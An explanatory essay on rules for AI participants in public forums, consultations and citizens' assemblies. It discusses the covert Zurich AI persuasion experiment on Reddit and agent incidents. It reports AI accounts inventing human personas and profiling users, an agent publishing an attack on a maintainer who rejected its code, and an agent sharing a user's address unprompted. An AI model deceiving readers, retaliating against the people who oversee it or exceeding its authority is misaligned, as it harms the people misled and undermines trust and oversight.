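# Rules for AI participants in human public deliberation

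## What an AI participant is, and where public deliberation happens

In public deliberation, people discuss a common question and give one another reasons, either in public or on the public's behalf. This happens in comment threads under news stories, in written comments to government agencies on proposed rules, and in assemblies of citizens chosen by lot. AI systems now write in some of these places. An AI participant is an AI system whose own output appears as a contribution to a discussion among people, no matter who deployed it. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Three rules recur in proposals for governing AI participants: they must disclose that they are AI, limit how much they post, and refrain from persuading.

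### Degrees of AI involvement

A rule that suits one degree of AI involvement may make no sense for another. Requiring a label on every spellchecked text, for instance, would mean labeling nearly everything. The steps below are ordered from the most human work to the least, except the last, where the AI has a different role.

1. A person writes and an AI tidies up. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, an article on a blog about Wikipedia, carries a note of this kind: the author used Anthropic's model Claude to sort notes and as a copy-editor, often ignored its suggestions, and wrote the final text himself.

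2. An AI drafts and a person posts. In 2023 Wikipedia's volunteers set up a clean-up group to deal with people who pasted chatbot answers into the encyclopedia.

3. An agent writes and a person approves. An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop, so that it can take one step after another without a fresh request each time. An illustration in SpaceXAI's *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026) has a bot that has drafted eight introductory messages, which wait in a customer database until the user sends them. Replies to a comment thread could wait in the same way.

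4. An agent posts unprompted. In March 2026 an agent called TomWikiAssist wrote and edited Wikipedia articles. Its operator had told it only to contribute to articles it found interesting, according to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026), which drew on reporting by the news site 404 Media.

5. One principal runs many agents. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) offers each subscriber a "team of always-on agents" for office work. In a discussion the same arrangement lets one person speak through many accounts, as researchers did with undisclosed AI accounts on the Reddit forum r/changemyview.

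6. An AI moderates or summarises. On the platform Polis, participants write short statements and vote on one another's, and software maps the groups of opinion that result. Making full sense of one such exercise takes people dozens of hours, by the estimate of Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares*, who see summarising and moderation as work that language models could take on.

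Using AI to fix spelling or pasting in an AI draft is AI-assisted writing, because a person posts the text as their own and is responsible for it. An agent that posts unprompted is an AI participant, and so is each agent in a team. If a person reads an agent's draft and publishes it under their own name, the case is much like pasting. If the agent has its own account and a person only approves its posts, the agent is the participant. The distinction will be less clear in practice, since someone who approves dozens of replies in quick succession has probably not read them.

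An AI moderator or summariser takes no side and usually contributes nothing of its own on the question, so it is not ordinarily an AI participant. It can still matter more than a participant. A summariser, for example, determines whose views a minister or a latecomer will hear about.

The name on an account is not enough to identify who is writing. AI agents increasingly work through their users' accounts, and readers then see a familiar name above words that the named person has never read.

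### Forums, consultations and assemblies

Open forums and comment threads are the least organised of the three settings. Anyone may join, nobody has to reach a decision, and the talk stops when people lose interest. Following the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, Goldberg and colleagues place such talk on an informal track of public life, where unconstrained conversation shapes the agenda for the formal track of parliaments and courts. A forum serves its purpose if people notice problems there and meet arguments they would not have thought of. Goldberg and colleagues write that this can go wrong even without AI. If a platform ranks posts by the reactions they draw, a small group of very active and extreme users can crowd out the moderate majority, and readers come away thinking the public is more divided than it is.

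Bystanders read a discussion without taking part in it, and no message addresses them. They are nearly everyone on a forum. Usability researcher Jakob Nielsen's 2006 rule of thumb was that in most online communities 90% of users only read, 9% contribute a little, and 1% write almost everything. The proportions vary by site and the figures are old, but people still have the same reasons to read without writing. Writing takes more effort, commits them to what they say, and invites a reply. So when an AI participant answers one person in a thread, most of the people it may influence are bystanders.

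Official consultations belong to the formal track. A public body publishes a proposed rule or decision, invites written comments for a fixed period, and considers them before it decides. Federal agencies in the United States have to do this for most of their rules. Consultations give officials facts and objections they lack. A fisherman, for example, knows things about a harbour that the ministry does not. Because a consultation is not a vote, ten thousand copies of one comment count as only one argument, although the volume can still impress a politician. The comments are addressed to the officials who read them. The bystanders are those who later open the published file, including journalists, campaigners, rival companies and sometimes judges. Any single comment may have few such readers, or none. The wider public more often sees only a count of how many people wrote in on each side.

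A citizens' assembly is a group of citizens, chosen by lot, who learn about a question, discuss it and make recommendations. The lottery brings in people who would never go to a public meeting, and weeks of hearings and small-group discussion give them time to form a considered view. Ireland convened an assembly of 99 citizens in 2016 to consider abortion and other subjects. Everyone in the room takes part, so the bystanders are the people outside it who watch the sessions, read the recommendations or have to live with the result. More than two million people voted in the Irish referendum on abortion that followed in 2018. Some assemblies also use systems like Polis to gather opinions from the broader public, as Goldberg and colleagues describe, which allows contributions from outside the group chosen by lot.

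An AI participant is easiest to imagine in a forum, where a newcomer often needs only an account. A consultation requires little more than a written submission. An assembly is open only to invited participants, and organisers tend to be the ones who bring in AI, as a note-taker or facilitator.

### The three rules

Stated exactly, the rules are these:

- Disclosure: an AI participant makes clear, wherever its contribution appears, that an AI produced it and, on stricter versions, who its principal is.
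- Limited volume: an AI participant stays within a set limit on how many contributions it, its account or its principal may make, or on the share of a discussion that AI may fill.
- No persuasion: an AI participant makes no attempt to change what anyone, whether taking part or only reading, believes, favours or does on the question under discussion.

The ban on persuasion covers honest argument as well as manipulation, which is persuasion that deceives people or bypasses their judgement. Many people who would forbid an AI to manipulate see nothing wrong with it making a fair case.

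An AI participant can break any one of the rules while keeping the others, so each rule needs its own justification. Suppose that the residents of a town are arguing on a local forum about closing the high street to cars, and that the forum allows an AI three posts in a thread. A clearly labelled agent that posts twice, urging closure both times, breaks only the ban on persuasion. If the same agent instead answers three hundred questions about when the council meets and where to send a letter, it breaks only the limit on volume. If it answers two such questions under the name of an invented local shopkeeper, it breaks only the rule on disclosure.

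*Cornelius Puschmann on ChatGPT and public communication* (ZeMKI, 2025), a short statement by a communication researcher at the University of Bremen, illustrates what people fear. Puschmann worries that bots fill deliberative spaces with so much repetitive and emotional material that readers can no longer tell authentic messages from coordinated ones. He adds that suspicion alone does damage, because people who think they may be reading bots trust everyone less. He recommends clear labels and closer monitoring by platforms. The statement reports no measurements, and labels would not reduce the amount of repetitive material.

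Disclosure has the longest history of the three. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) recommended that robots' machine nature be transparent and that each autonomous robot have a registered legal custodian, which is close to what the stricter version of disclosure requires. The best-known formulation is from the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh, who proposed a two-part law in *Turing's Red Flag* (2015). Designers should build an autonomous system so that people are unlikely to mistake it for anything else, and the system should identify itself at the start of any interaction with another agent, including another AI. He called it the Turing Red Flag law, after the computing pioneer Alan Turing and a British act of 1865 that required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of every motor vehicle.

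Walsh knew that the comparison also counted against his proposal. The act held motor vehicles back more than safety required, railway companies profited from it, and Parliament dropped the flag in 1896. He still defended the sentiment that people have a right to a warning until society has adjusted to a new technology. He also accepted that society might one day repeal a Turing Red Flag law for the same reason. This argument for a warning weakens as AI contributions become ordinary, but he gave another that doesn't. He suspected that online poker players would want to know if an opponent is a machine that never tires and computes odds very accurately, and they would want to know this however common such opponents became.

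The proposal leaves two gaps when applied to public deliberation. First, Walsh treated computer-written text as a grey area because the programs that wrote company earnings reports in 2015 were neither autonomous nor interactive. An agent that argues in a forum is both, so the law would plainly cover it, but an AI-written draft that a person pastes in remains a grey area. Second, the proposal has a system identify itself at the start of an interaction, which leaves out bystanders who scroll into the middle of a thread and never interact with it. *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022) restates the proposal with the same wording about the start of an interaction.

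### Agents that act through their users' accounts

Running an automated account used to take some programming and some intent, but by late 2026 a subscription is enough. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on December 2, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to customers who pay $20 a month, instead of requiring a $100 plan, and brought them to the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland. Dots can browse, send email and buy things without waiting for a request, through whichever accounts the user connects. Running costs are also falling. OpenAI told reporters that one of its newer models handles the harder everyday tasks at about a seventh of the cost of GPT-6 Astra, its previous top model.

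Matt Robb, a reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's rival agent, Muse, handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. According to Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*, Muse struck a deal, gave out his home address and, when the buyer arrived, sent the message "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb knew nothing about it. The buyer believed throughout that he was talking to Robb, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting. Although this was a private sale, an agent that can answer a buyer from someone's account can also reply from it to a neighbour's post about the high street, if the user's permissions and the platform allow.

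Such agents have begun posting in public. Bot Mutiny's *Man Sues Meta After Muse AI Agent Linked Pages Disabled* (2026), citing 404 Media, reports that a business owner in South Carolina had a Muse agent make videos and post them on his company's Facebook pages. Meta's moderation then disabled the pages, reportedly because it flagged the agent as a suspected hacker, and the owner sued Meta. If this account is right, Meta's safeguards failed to recognise Meta's own agent working for a customer, so readers may well struggle to recognise such agents too.

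The clearest documented case of an agent entering a human argument without specific instructions comes from software development. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) is a first-hand account by Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. The project requires that a human understand any new code submitted to it. In February 2026 an agent under the name MJ Rathbun submitted a request to change the code, which Shambaugh closed. The agent then looked into his past contributions and personal information, and published an article accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and guarding a "little fiefdom". The programmer Willison (2026) noted that it also replied to the closed request with a link to the article.

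Judging how far it acted alone means relying on its anonymous operator, who came forward that month. In his account, reported in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he told the agent to find projects, submit code and check regularly for mentions of itself. He also gave it a personality file with lines such as "Have strong opinions" and "Don't stand down". His day-to-day messages were short, such as "Respond how you want." He says he neither initiated the article nor read it before it appeared. Shambaugh believes him, but the operator had an obvious motive to play down his part, and he left the agent running for six days after the article came out. Even if his account is accurate, his general instructions did much to set the tone.

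MJ Rathbun wrote openly as an AI and did not post in bulk, so neither a rule requiring only an AI label nor a cap on volume would have stopped it. It tried to persuade people and had some success. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the people who commented on the affair took the agent's side. They could not learn at the time who was operating it. The operator had switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

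TomWikiAssist, the Wikipedia agent, is weaker evidence of independence. It admitted to being an AI after human editors flagged its writing. After they blocked it, it accused one of them of misconduct on its talk page and protested on a blog. Its operator has since said that he might have suggested writing about the episode, according to Particle.news' *Wikipedia Blocks AI Agent as Editors Enforce New Ban on LLM-Written Text*. Some editors wondered whether the agent was really a person pretending to be one. One of them, quoted in The Wikipedian, thought the question made no practical difference because volunteers would have to deal with either in the same way.

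## The undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit's r/changemyview

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich ran AI accounts that passed as people on r/changemyview, a debating forum on Reddit. They wanted to find out how well AI persuades people who do not know they are arguing with an AI. Most of what the accounts wrote is public, as is much of the dispute that followed, so the case is a good test for the proposed rules.

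### The forum and its delta

Kal Turnbull, a Scottish teenager, founded r/changemyview in 2013, and by 2025 it had about 3.8 million members. A user posts an opinion that they accept may be flawed, and every direct reply has to challenge at least part of it. Replies further down the thread may agree with the opinion. If a reply changes the poster's view, even partly, the poster answers it with a delta (∆), the symbol mathematicians use for change. Users regard deltas as an honour, and the forum displays each person's total beside their name.

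The forum's rules already prohibited bots and AI-generated content unless the user disclosed them. The moderators restated this rule in the announcement that made the experiment public on April 26, 2025, and called the forum "a decidedly human space". The AI Incident Database has a copy of the announcement, *META* (2025).

### How the experiment worked

The researchers began with 34 accounts. Within two weeks, Reddit had hidden the posts of 21 of them from other users, while the other 13 stayed active, as Ho reported in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*.

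The researchers described their procedure in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a draft they circulated anonymously. Software selected new posts that an AI could answer without knowing recent news and randomly assigned each one to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post's title and text. In the personalised condition, they also saw a separate model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on up to 100 of the poster's most recent posts and comments. In the "community aligned" condition, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the team had trained further on comments that had earned deltas wrote the replies. For each post, the models produced 16 candidate replies, and an AI judge chose one through a knockout tournament. The researchers say they read every comment to make sure it was harmless.

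The instructions for the profiling model included a false statement that the users had given informed consent, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

The AI also posted as people who did not exist and gave them personal histories. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* quotes a prompt from the study's planning documents that forbade lying about facts and real events but allowed the model to "make up a persona" with past experiences. One account claimed to have a wife whose parents had come from El Salvador and described her relatives' views on immigration. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes others that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter, and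 a worker at a domestic violence shelter.

### What the deltas measure

The accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. That is about 7.7 deltas per 100 comments. The draft has much higher rates:

| Condition | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
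| Personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Community aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2–3% |

From these figures the researchers concluded that their AI was three to six times as persuasive as people on the forum.

The percentages in the draft are higher partly because they leave out so many posts. When the researchers wrote it, the experiment was still running and the accounts had replied to 1,061 posts. The researchers then excluded every post that had since been deleted, which left 478. This could easily have inflated the AI's success rate, because a poster who refused to change their view and then deleted the thread would disappear from the results, while one who had awarded a delta had less reason to delete theirs. The researchers did not state whether they had filtered the human comments in the same way. Across all 1,783 comments, the AI's rate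 was a little under three times the human baseline. That comparison is also imperfect, since the total may include comments that Reddit had hidden and that nobody could have rewarded.

The archive that the moderators later released with Reddit's permission gives a third count, 1,532 comments from 33 accounts. The most likely explanation for the 251 missing comments is that someone removed them before the moderators compiled the archive.

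For the human baseline, the researchers included only direct replies to a post, and counted a reply as successful if a delta appeared anywhere in the conversation below it. This favoured the humans, who got credit even when the delta went to someone else's follow-up. But the baseline included quick, casual replies, while each AI reply was the best of 16 drafts. The researchers therefore also compared the AI with individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. The personalised replies did better than about 99% of these users, and about 98% of those who had already earned at least 30 deltas. The community-aligned replies did better than only about three quarters of the users with at least 30 deltas.

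Even so, the AI could invent personal experience, which an honest human debater cannot do. Willison points out that the comparison may show only that making up a moving personal story wins more arguments than sticking to the truth, whether or not a machine does the writing. The researchers did not test invented experience separately, so nobody can tell how much of the AI's lead came from it. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, add that some of the posters may themselves have been bots, but do not estimate how many.

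Personalising the AI's arguments by guessing people's ethnicity and politics from their posting history brought no detectable gain in persuasiveness. The personalised AI led the generic version by 1.2 percentage points, and the two confidence intervals overlap almost completely, although The Decoder describes the personalised version as the most persuasive.

A delta records the reaction of the original poster, who came to the forum asking for counter-arguments and was expected to reward good ones. It does not show whether the change of mind lasted a week. People who have not asked for an argument may be much harder to persuade. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) found that a chatbot covertly arguing against its users' opinions shifted those opinions by the equivalent of about one percentage point.

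The experiment also provides almost no evidence about bystanders, who were probably most of the audience. If readers changed their minds without saying so, there is no record of it. The only evidence of readers' reactions is the more than 10,000 points of "comment karma" that the accounts collected, a score based on other users' votes. Readers evidently liked many of the comments, but they may have voted for a comment because it persuaded them, because they already agreed or because they enjoyed the story.

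### What the accounts wrote

Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to label all 1,532 comments in the archive. They found that 67.2% of the comments referred to a social identity or claimed one. The AI claimed an identity for itself in 42.9% of the comments. The rest of the 67.2% only mentioned other people's identities, and the category was broad enough to include a comment about whether teenagers seek out mental health diagnoses.

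In 64.7% of comments, the AI appealed to something it claimed to have lived through or seen. An AI has no job, family or childhood, so if the labels are right, about two thirds of the comments contained a false claim about their author. The AI posed as an expert far less often, citing formal credentials in 3.9% of comments.

Jaidka and Ahmed also found disagreement in 93.3% of comments and some concession or agreement in 72.6%. They treat the high rate of disagreement as a distinguishing feature of the covert AI, because agreement and disagreement were about equally common in earlier collections of human comments from the forum. But the forum requires direct replies to disagree with something. A fair comparison would use human replies to the same posts, which Jaidka and Ahmed acknowledge they did not have.

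The labels also call for some caution. Jaidka and Ahmed had two people check 400 of the model's labels for errors of reasoning, but reviewed only 100 cases for the identity labels behind the headline figure. The archive also doesn't record which condition produced which comment, so it can't show whether the AI invented identities to match the people it had profiled.

### The dispute over consent

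The researchers defended the secrecy by arguing that people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them, and that malicious users of AI give no warning. An experiment with consent would therefore have missed what they wanted to measure. They added that posters on this forum ask to hear arguments against their views, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules.

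The moderators replied that OpenAI had tested its models without deceiving anyone. It used a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions and, according to Alpert and Adams, recruited people to evaluate the posts. That design is plainly safer, but it measures whether recruited readers find a reply persuasive, not whether the reply changes the mind of the person who holds the opinion. The moderators therefore went too far when they wrote that the Zurich study "demonstrates nothing new".

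Their objection about permission was stronger. Even if the posters had to be unaware, the researchers could have asked the moderators first without spoiling the experiment. The moderators say they would have refused, but that does not justify failing to ask. They do work with researchers, and for *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, one of them gave Retraction Watch a list of studies in which the forum had taken part.

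Research ethics does allow studies without consent in some circumstances. Under US rules, as Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, explain, an ethics board can waive it on four conditions:

- the risk to participants is minimal;
- the waiver does not harm their rights or welfare;
- the research could not practicably be done otherwise;
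- participants get the relevant information afterwards, where appropriate.

The Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst applied similar tests to the Zurich study in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). She would have required the moderators' permission and a debriefing that let participants withdraw their data. She thought posing as a trauma therapist probably meant the study was no longer low-risk, because people do not share traumatic events in everyday life. She admitted that an ethics committee might not have foreseen such personas.

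The university's committee reviewed the plan in 2024 and called it "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. The researchers nevertheless told the moderators that the university had approved the study. The moderators accused them of switching from the "values based arguments" that the committee had considered to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

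After the moderators complained, the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning, but told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. It later changed its position, telling Swissinfo for *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that the researchers were responsible. This is hard to reconcile with the warning.

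Reddit banned the accounts. Ben Lee, the company's chief legal officer, condemned the experiment as both immoral and unlawful, and said that Reddit would make formal legal demands. The researchers decided not to publish, took the draft offline and apologized for the distress they had caused. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling but had not opened a formal investigation when Swissinfo spoke to her.

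Harm to individual posters is difficult to establish, but the harm to the forum is easier to see. Sara Gilbert, research director of a Cornell University lab on online communities, asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots. A forum for changing minds depends on its users mostly believing what strangers say about their own lives.

### Which wrongs the rules would have prevented

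Critics accused the researchers of hiding the AI, inventing biographies, profiling posters and experimenting on people without consent. A limit on volume would not have prevented any of this. The 13 surviving accounts posted about 10 to 15 comments a day on a forum that receives about 7,000, or roughly 0.2%. The archive's 1,532 comments were spread across 1,515 threads, so a cap of one AI comment per thread would have removed only 17 of them.

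A disclosure rule directly addresses hidden AI, but r/changemyview already had one, and the researchers knowingly broke it. A label would also have made the biographies largely pointless, since few readers would believe that an account marked as AI had a childhood, but it would not have forbidden them. Willison recalls that Meta's AI, clearly labelled, once posted in a Facebook group that it had a child in a New York school programme. Anyone who wants to stop AI from claiming human experience needs a separate rule against it.

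A ban on AI persuasion would have ruled out the whole experiment and removed the motive for the profiling and false biographies. It would also have prevented AI from replying directly to any post on r/changemyview, because the forum requires every direct reply to challenge the poster's view. The ban would have applied both to the account that posed as an abuse survivor and to a labelled AI that made an honest case to someone who had asked for one.

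None of the three rules forbids profiling itself. An openly labelled AI could still work out a poster's age, ethnicity and politics before answering a neutral question. A ban on profiling would protect people's privacy, but judging by the generic condition, it would have left the AI about as persuasive.

Labeling an account as AI also does not secure consent to research. A poster who sees the label knows that an AI is replying, but not that the exchange is part of a study. The stricter form of disclosure, which names the principal, would have been more informative, since a poster who saw a university research team named on the account could have guessed that the exchange was being studied. A requirement to get the moderators' permission first would have kept the experiment off the forum, if the researchers had obeyed it.

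## Whether an AI can have a place in deliberation

The Zurich accounts used false identities. An honest AI that posted under a label, with the moderators' permission, would still raise the question of whether a machine can deliberate with people or only post text where they deliberate. Theorists of deliberative democracy have described in the most detail what deliberation involves. They hold that a collective decision gets its legitimacy from public reasoning among the people subject to it.

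### What deliberation asks of its participants

Joshua Cohen (1989) described a democratic association in *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* as one that justifies its terms "through public argument and reasoning among equal citizens". Fabienne Peter quotes this in *Deliberative Democracy* as an early and very influential account. In *Communicative Ethics*, Habermas (1998) named four conditions that people take for granted whenever they argue in earnest: nobody with a relevant contribution is excluded, everyone has an equal chance to contribute, participants mean what they say, and only the better reasons lead them to accept or reject a claim. He also held that anyone who claims something is true accepts a duty to defend the claim against future objections, knowing it may be wrong. He was writing about moral argument, but thought the underlying principle could also apply to lawmaking.

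Between them, Cohen and Habermas ask participants for reasons, sincerity, equal voice, openness to correction and answerability.

An AI participant can give reasons and respond to objections, and readers can check its arguments as they would any other text. Habermas wanted reasons to be addressed to the people affected, who could then contest them. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) contrasts this with a recent proposal for AI systems to model affected people's objections in advance, which it treats as a "soft" version of his programme. An agent in a town forum is better placed than such a system because the residents can object for themselves.

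Sincerity is harder for an AI. Even if a language model has beliefs, which philosophers dispute, an agent told to argue for closing the high street to cars would have argued for keeping it open under different instructions, and readers could not tell this from its posts. Barristers also argue as instructed, but this misleads nobody because the court knows whose case they are putting. If a principal believes what the agent writes, the principal can likewise supply the sincerity the agent lacks. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website built on this understanding, where agents interview their users, write opinions for them and rank proposed group statements, but "do not hold perspectives of their own".

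Participants owe one another an equal voice, so a resident who never gets a turn has a grievance. If an AI is stopped after two posts, only the person it acts for could have one. The larger difficulty is that agents may make people's influence less equal, which is also the main argument for capping how much AI may post. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran 5,947 discussions in which agents, each representing a simulated person, divided a budget among four priorities. Every agent sent one message per round, but the final budget was closer to the wishes of simulated people who had told their agents to write at greater length, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5, and less if they ran on Mistral Large. If the same holds for real people,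 a resident with a better model or shrewder instructions gains an advantage that the neighbours cannot see.

Models change their answers when someone challenges them, sometimes too readily. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, count this tendency to agree with the user, known as sycophancy, among the main hazards of using AI in public debate. An agent that changes its answer because of pressure rather than reasons is not open to correction in Habermas's sense. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tests whether agents built from real people's survey answers change their positions because of what the others wrote or would have changed them anyway.

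A principal can learn from a discussion only if its content reaches them. If a neighbour shows that an agent relied on an out-of-date bus timetable, the agent can withdraw its claim immediately while its principal goes on believing it. Anthis and colleagues also ran an experiment with 746 people. Participants changed their views on policy more when they joined a discussion themselves than when an agent spoke for them. Even when people joined, the other speakers were AI agents, so the experiment does not show how much people would learn from one another.

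Answerability has two parts, explaining what one said and bearing the consequences. An agent can explain itself at any time to everyone who asks, but it pays no damages and has no standing among neighbours that it would be ashamed to lose. When the agent MJ Rathbun published its attack on Scott Shambaugh, he could reply, but he could hold nobody responsible until the operator came forward. A principal can both explain and bear the consequences as long as people can find out who the principal is, which is one reason to prefer the stricter form of disclosure.

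No real town meeting satisfies all five demands. Jane Mansbridge and colleagues therefore proposed in 2012 that theorists judge the whole system of public talk as well as its parts. They asked whether the system informs people's opinions, fosters mutual respect and includes a wide range of voices. By this standard, an agent's post that nobody sincerely means could still be useful if it is accurate and residents learn from it. Posts that are harmless individually can also be harmful by this standard if together they leave people unwilling to trust strangers.

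### The argument for exclusion

The case that an AI cannot be a party to deliberation goes as follows:

1. Deliberation is an exchange among those whom its outcome will bind and who must answer for what they say.
2. The outcome does not bind an AI.
3. An AI cannot answer for what it says.
4. Therefore an AI is not a party to deliberation.

The idea that deliberation belongs to those it binds comes from the ideal of self-rule. Cristina Lafont, in *Is the Ideal of a Deliberative Democracy Coherent?*, explains that the governed should make the laws they are subject to, so a wise decision made for them by someone else would not be enough. A passage presented as Cohen's in Crooked Timber's *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009) adds a practical reason, which is that people are unlikely to accept the discipline of reasoning together if they can escape the result. For example, a firm that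 can cheaply move its investments elsewhere has little reason to listen to workers about labour standards. An AI has even less at stake in a town's traffic scheme. Having a principal is not enough to answer this argument, because some principals, such as a company abroad that runs agents in the town's forum, also have less at stake than the firm does.

Habermas is less restrictive about who may speak. He makes a norm's validity depend on the agreement of everyone it concerns, but opens the discussion to any "subject capable of speech and action" with something relevant to contribute. Someone could argue that this includes AI agents, since they write and act. But he also held that people become individuals only by growing up among others, so he was probably not describing anything like a language model.

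Most decisions that towns and agencies discuss, such as parking rules, do not bind an AI. A law on shutting down AI systems is a less clear case because it would affect them directly. If they had interests of their own, they might have a claim to be heard, but whether they have such interests is disputed.

The claim that an AI cannot answer for its words is true in the sense that it cannot bear the consequences, though it can usually explain what it said. The argument depends only on the first sense, because a speaker with nothing to lose has less reason to be careful, and others have less reason to rely on what it says.

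The argument therefore succeeds in showing that an AI is not a party to the deliberation, but it doesn't show that an AI may not speak. A party has a claim to be heard, and its agreement counts towards the outcome. Habermas calls each person's yes or no "nonsubstitutable", meaning that nobody else can give it for them. An AI has no such claim, and no yes or no of its own to give. Excluding it from speaking would require the further premise that only parties may speak, and deliberation among people has never worked that way. Citizens' assemblies hear from engineers who live elsewhere, and the person chairing a meeting often has no say in the decision.

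### Dennett on counterfeit people

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2023), in *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, argued from harm rather than from who counts as a party. AI had made it possible for anybody to produce fake people who pass as real online, and he called these the most dangerous artefacts in human history, weapons that, unlike nuclear bombs, can reproduce. According to the extracts in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he thought that trust would suffer badly even if people learned to spot the fakes. He argued that democracy needs the informed consent of the governed, and that the powerful could use such fakes to seize people's attention, exploit their fears and talk them into policies that leave them easier to manipulate, or people might stop paying attention altogether.

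Dennett wanted the law to forbid making counterfeit people and passing them along. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?* describes this as a total ban backed by the harshest penalties that morality permits. He also proposed a watermark, like the pattern that protects most of the world's banknotes, and devices that would warn users of a fake. He wanted companies to be liable for any misuse of their products.

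Some readers on Daily Nous thought Dennett had contradicted himself. He was known for the "intentional stance", the view that a system has beliefs to the extent that treating it as a believer helps to predict what it does. If that works for a chatbot, they asked, what is counterfeit about the chatbot? Another reader replied that Dennett had never equated having beliefs with being a person. This seems right, since a chatbot might have beliefs in his sense and still deceive people by posing as a mother of two.

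His comparison with forged money explains why the damage spreads beyond the people who are fooled. Once forgeries circulate, shopkeepers grow wary of genuine notes. Similarly, the invented abuse survivor on r/changemyview gave users a reason to doubt real survivors. An openly labelled agent is not a counterfeit person, just as marked play money is not a forgery. But his fear that AI will exploit people's anxieties could still apply to it, because a label would not necessarily change how the agent persuades.

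### Reasons to let AI contribute

An argument is as good as its premises and logic, whoever makes it. If the council counted traffic during the school holidays, the count is unrepresentative whether an AI agent or a resident points this out. But this applies only to claims that readers can check. They have to take "a car nearly hit me outside the bakery" on trust, and "I support the closure" matters only as a resident's wish.

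People also lose something when a forum excludes a good argument they would have wanted to hear. Habermas's ban on excluding relevant contributions protects them as well as the speaker, so an AI's readers may have an interest in its contribution even if the AI has no right to make it. The AI doesn't need an account to serve that interest, because a resident who learns about a traffic count from a chatbot can check it, post it herself and take responsibility for it. But if a forum requires this, nobody will hear the arguments that no resident thinks to ask for or dares to sign.

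AI can also help people whom public debate leaves out. Enríquez and colleagues note that town halls favour those with time, confidence and rhetorical skill over working parents, shift workers and people speaking a second language. Language models can translate, simplify technical material and help someone put a position into words. Goldberg and colleagues add that online harassment disproportionately affects women and marginalised groups, and leads some of them to stay silent. These points support AI-assisted writing at least as strongly as they support AI participants, and Enríquez and colleagues want AI to help citizens take part rather than replace them.

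In *Against Deliberation*, the political scientist Lynn Sanders (1997) questioned whether deliberation among humans is fair. Scudder (2015) summarises her objection, which the philosopher Iris Young shared: admitting only rational argument favours people who already have power, including white men, and excludes groups that speak in other ways, such as through emotion or rhetoric. Anyone who wants to exclude AI to protect equal voice needs to address this objection, because excluding AI would leave fluent speakers with the advantage they already have.

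Her objection doesn't straightforwardly favour AI, however. An agent that turns an angry, halting complaint into tidy paragraphs helps the person who complained, but it also conforms to the standard that only tidy paragraphs deserve a hearing. Sanders suggested giving more room to testimony, in which people tell their own stories in their own way. An AI has no such story to tell, and if it smooths out someone else's story, it may remove what made the story worth hearing.

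### Four roles for an AI

Much of the disagreement comes from treating everything an AI might do in a discussion as one activity. It could take any of four roles:

| Role | What the AI does | What the argument for exclusion implies | What matters most otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | Takes a position that is meant to count as its own | The AI cannot have this role | Readers may still use any argument they can check |
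| Spokesperson | Puts a principal's view | The principal must be bound by the outcome and answer for the words | Whether the AI represents the principal accurately |
| Expert witness | Supplies facts or analysis | The AI need not be bound, but someone must vouch for it | How much readers can check for themselves |
| Facilitator | Runs or summarises the discussion | The AI need not be bound, but the organisers must answer for it | Whether it treats all views and ways of speaking fairly |

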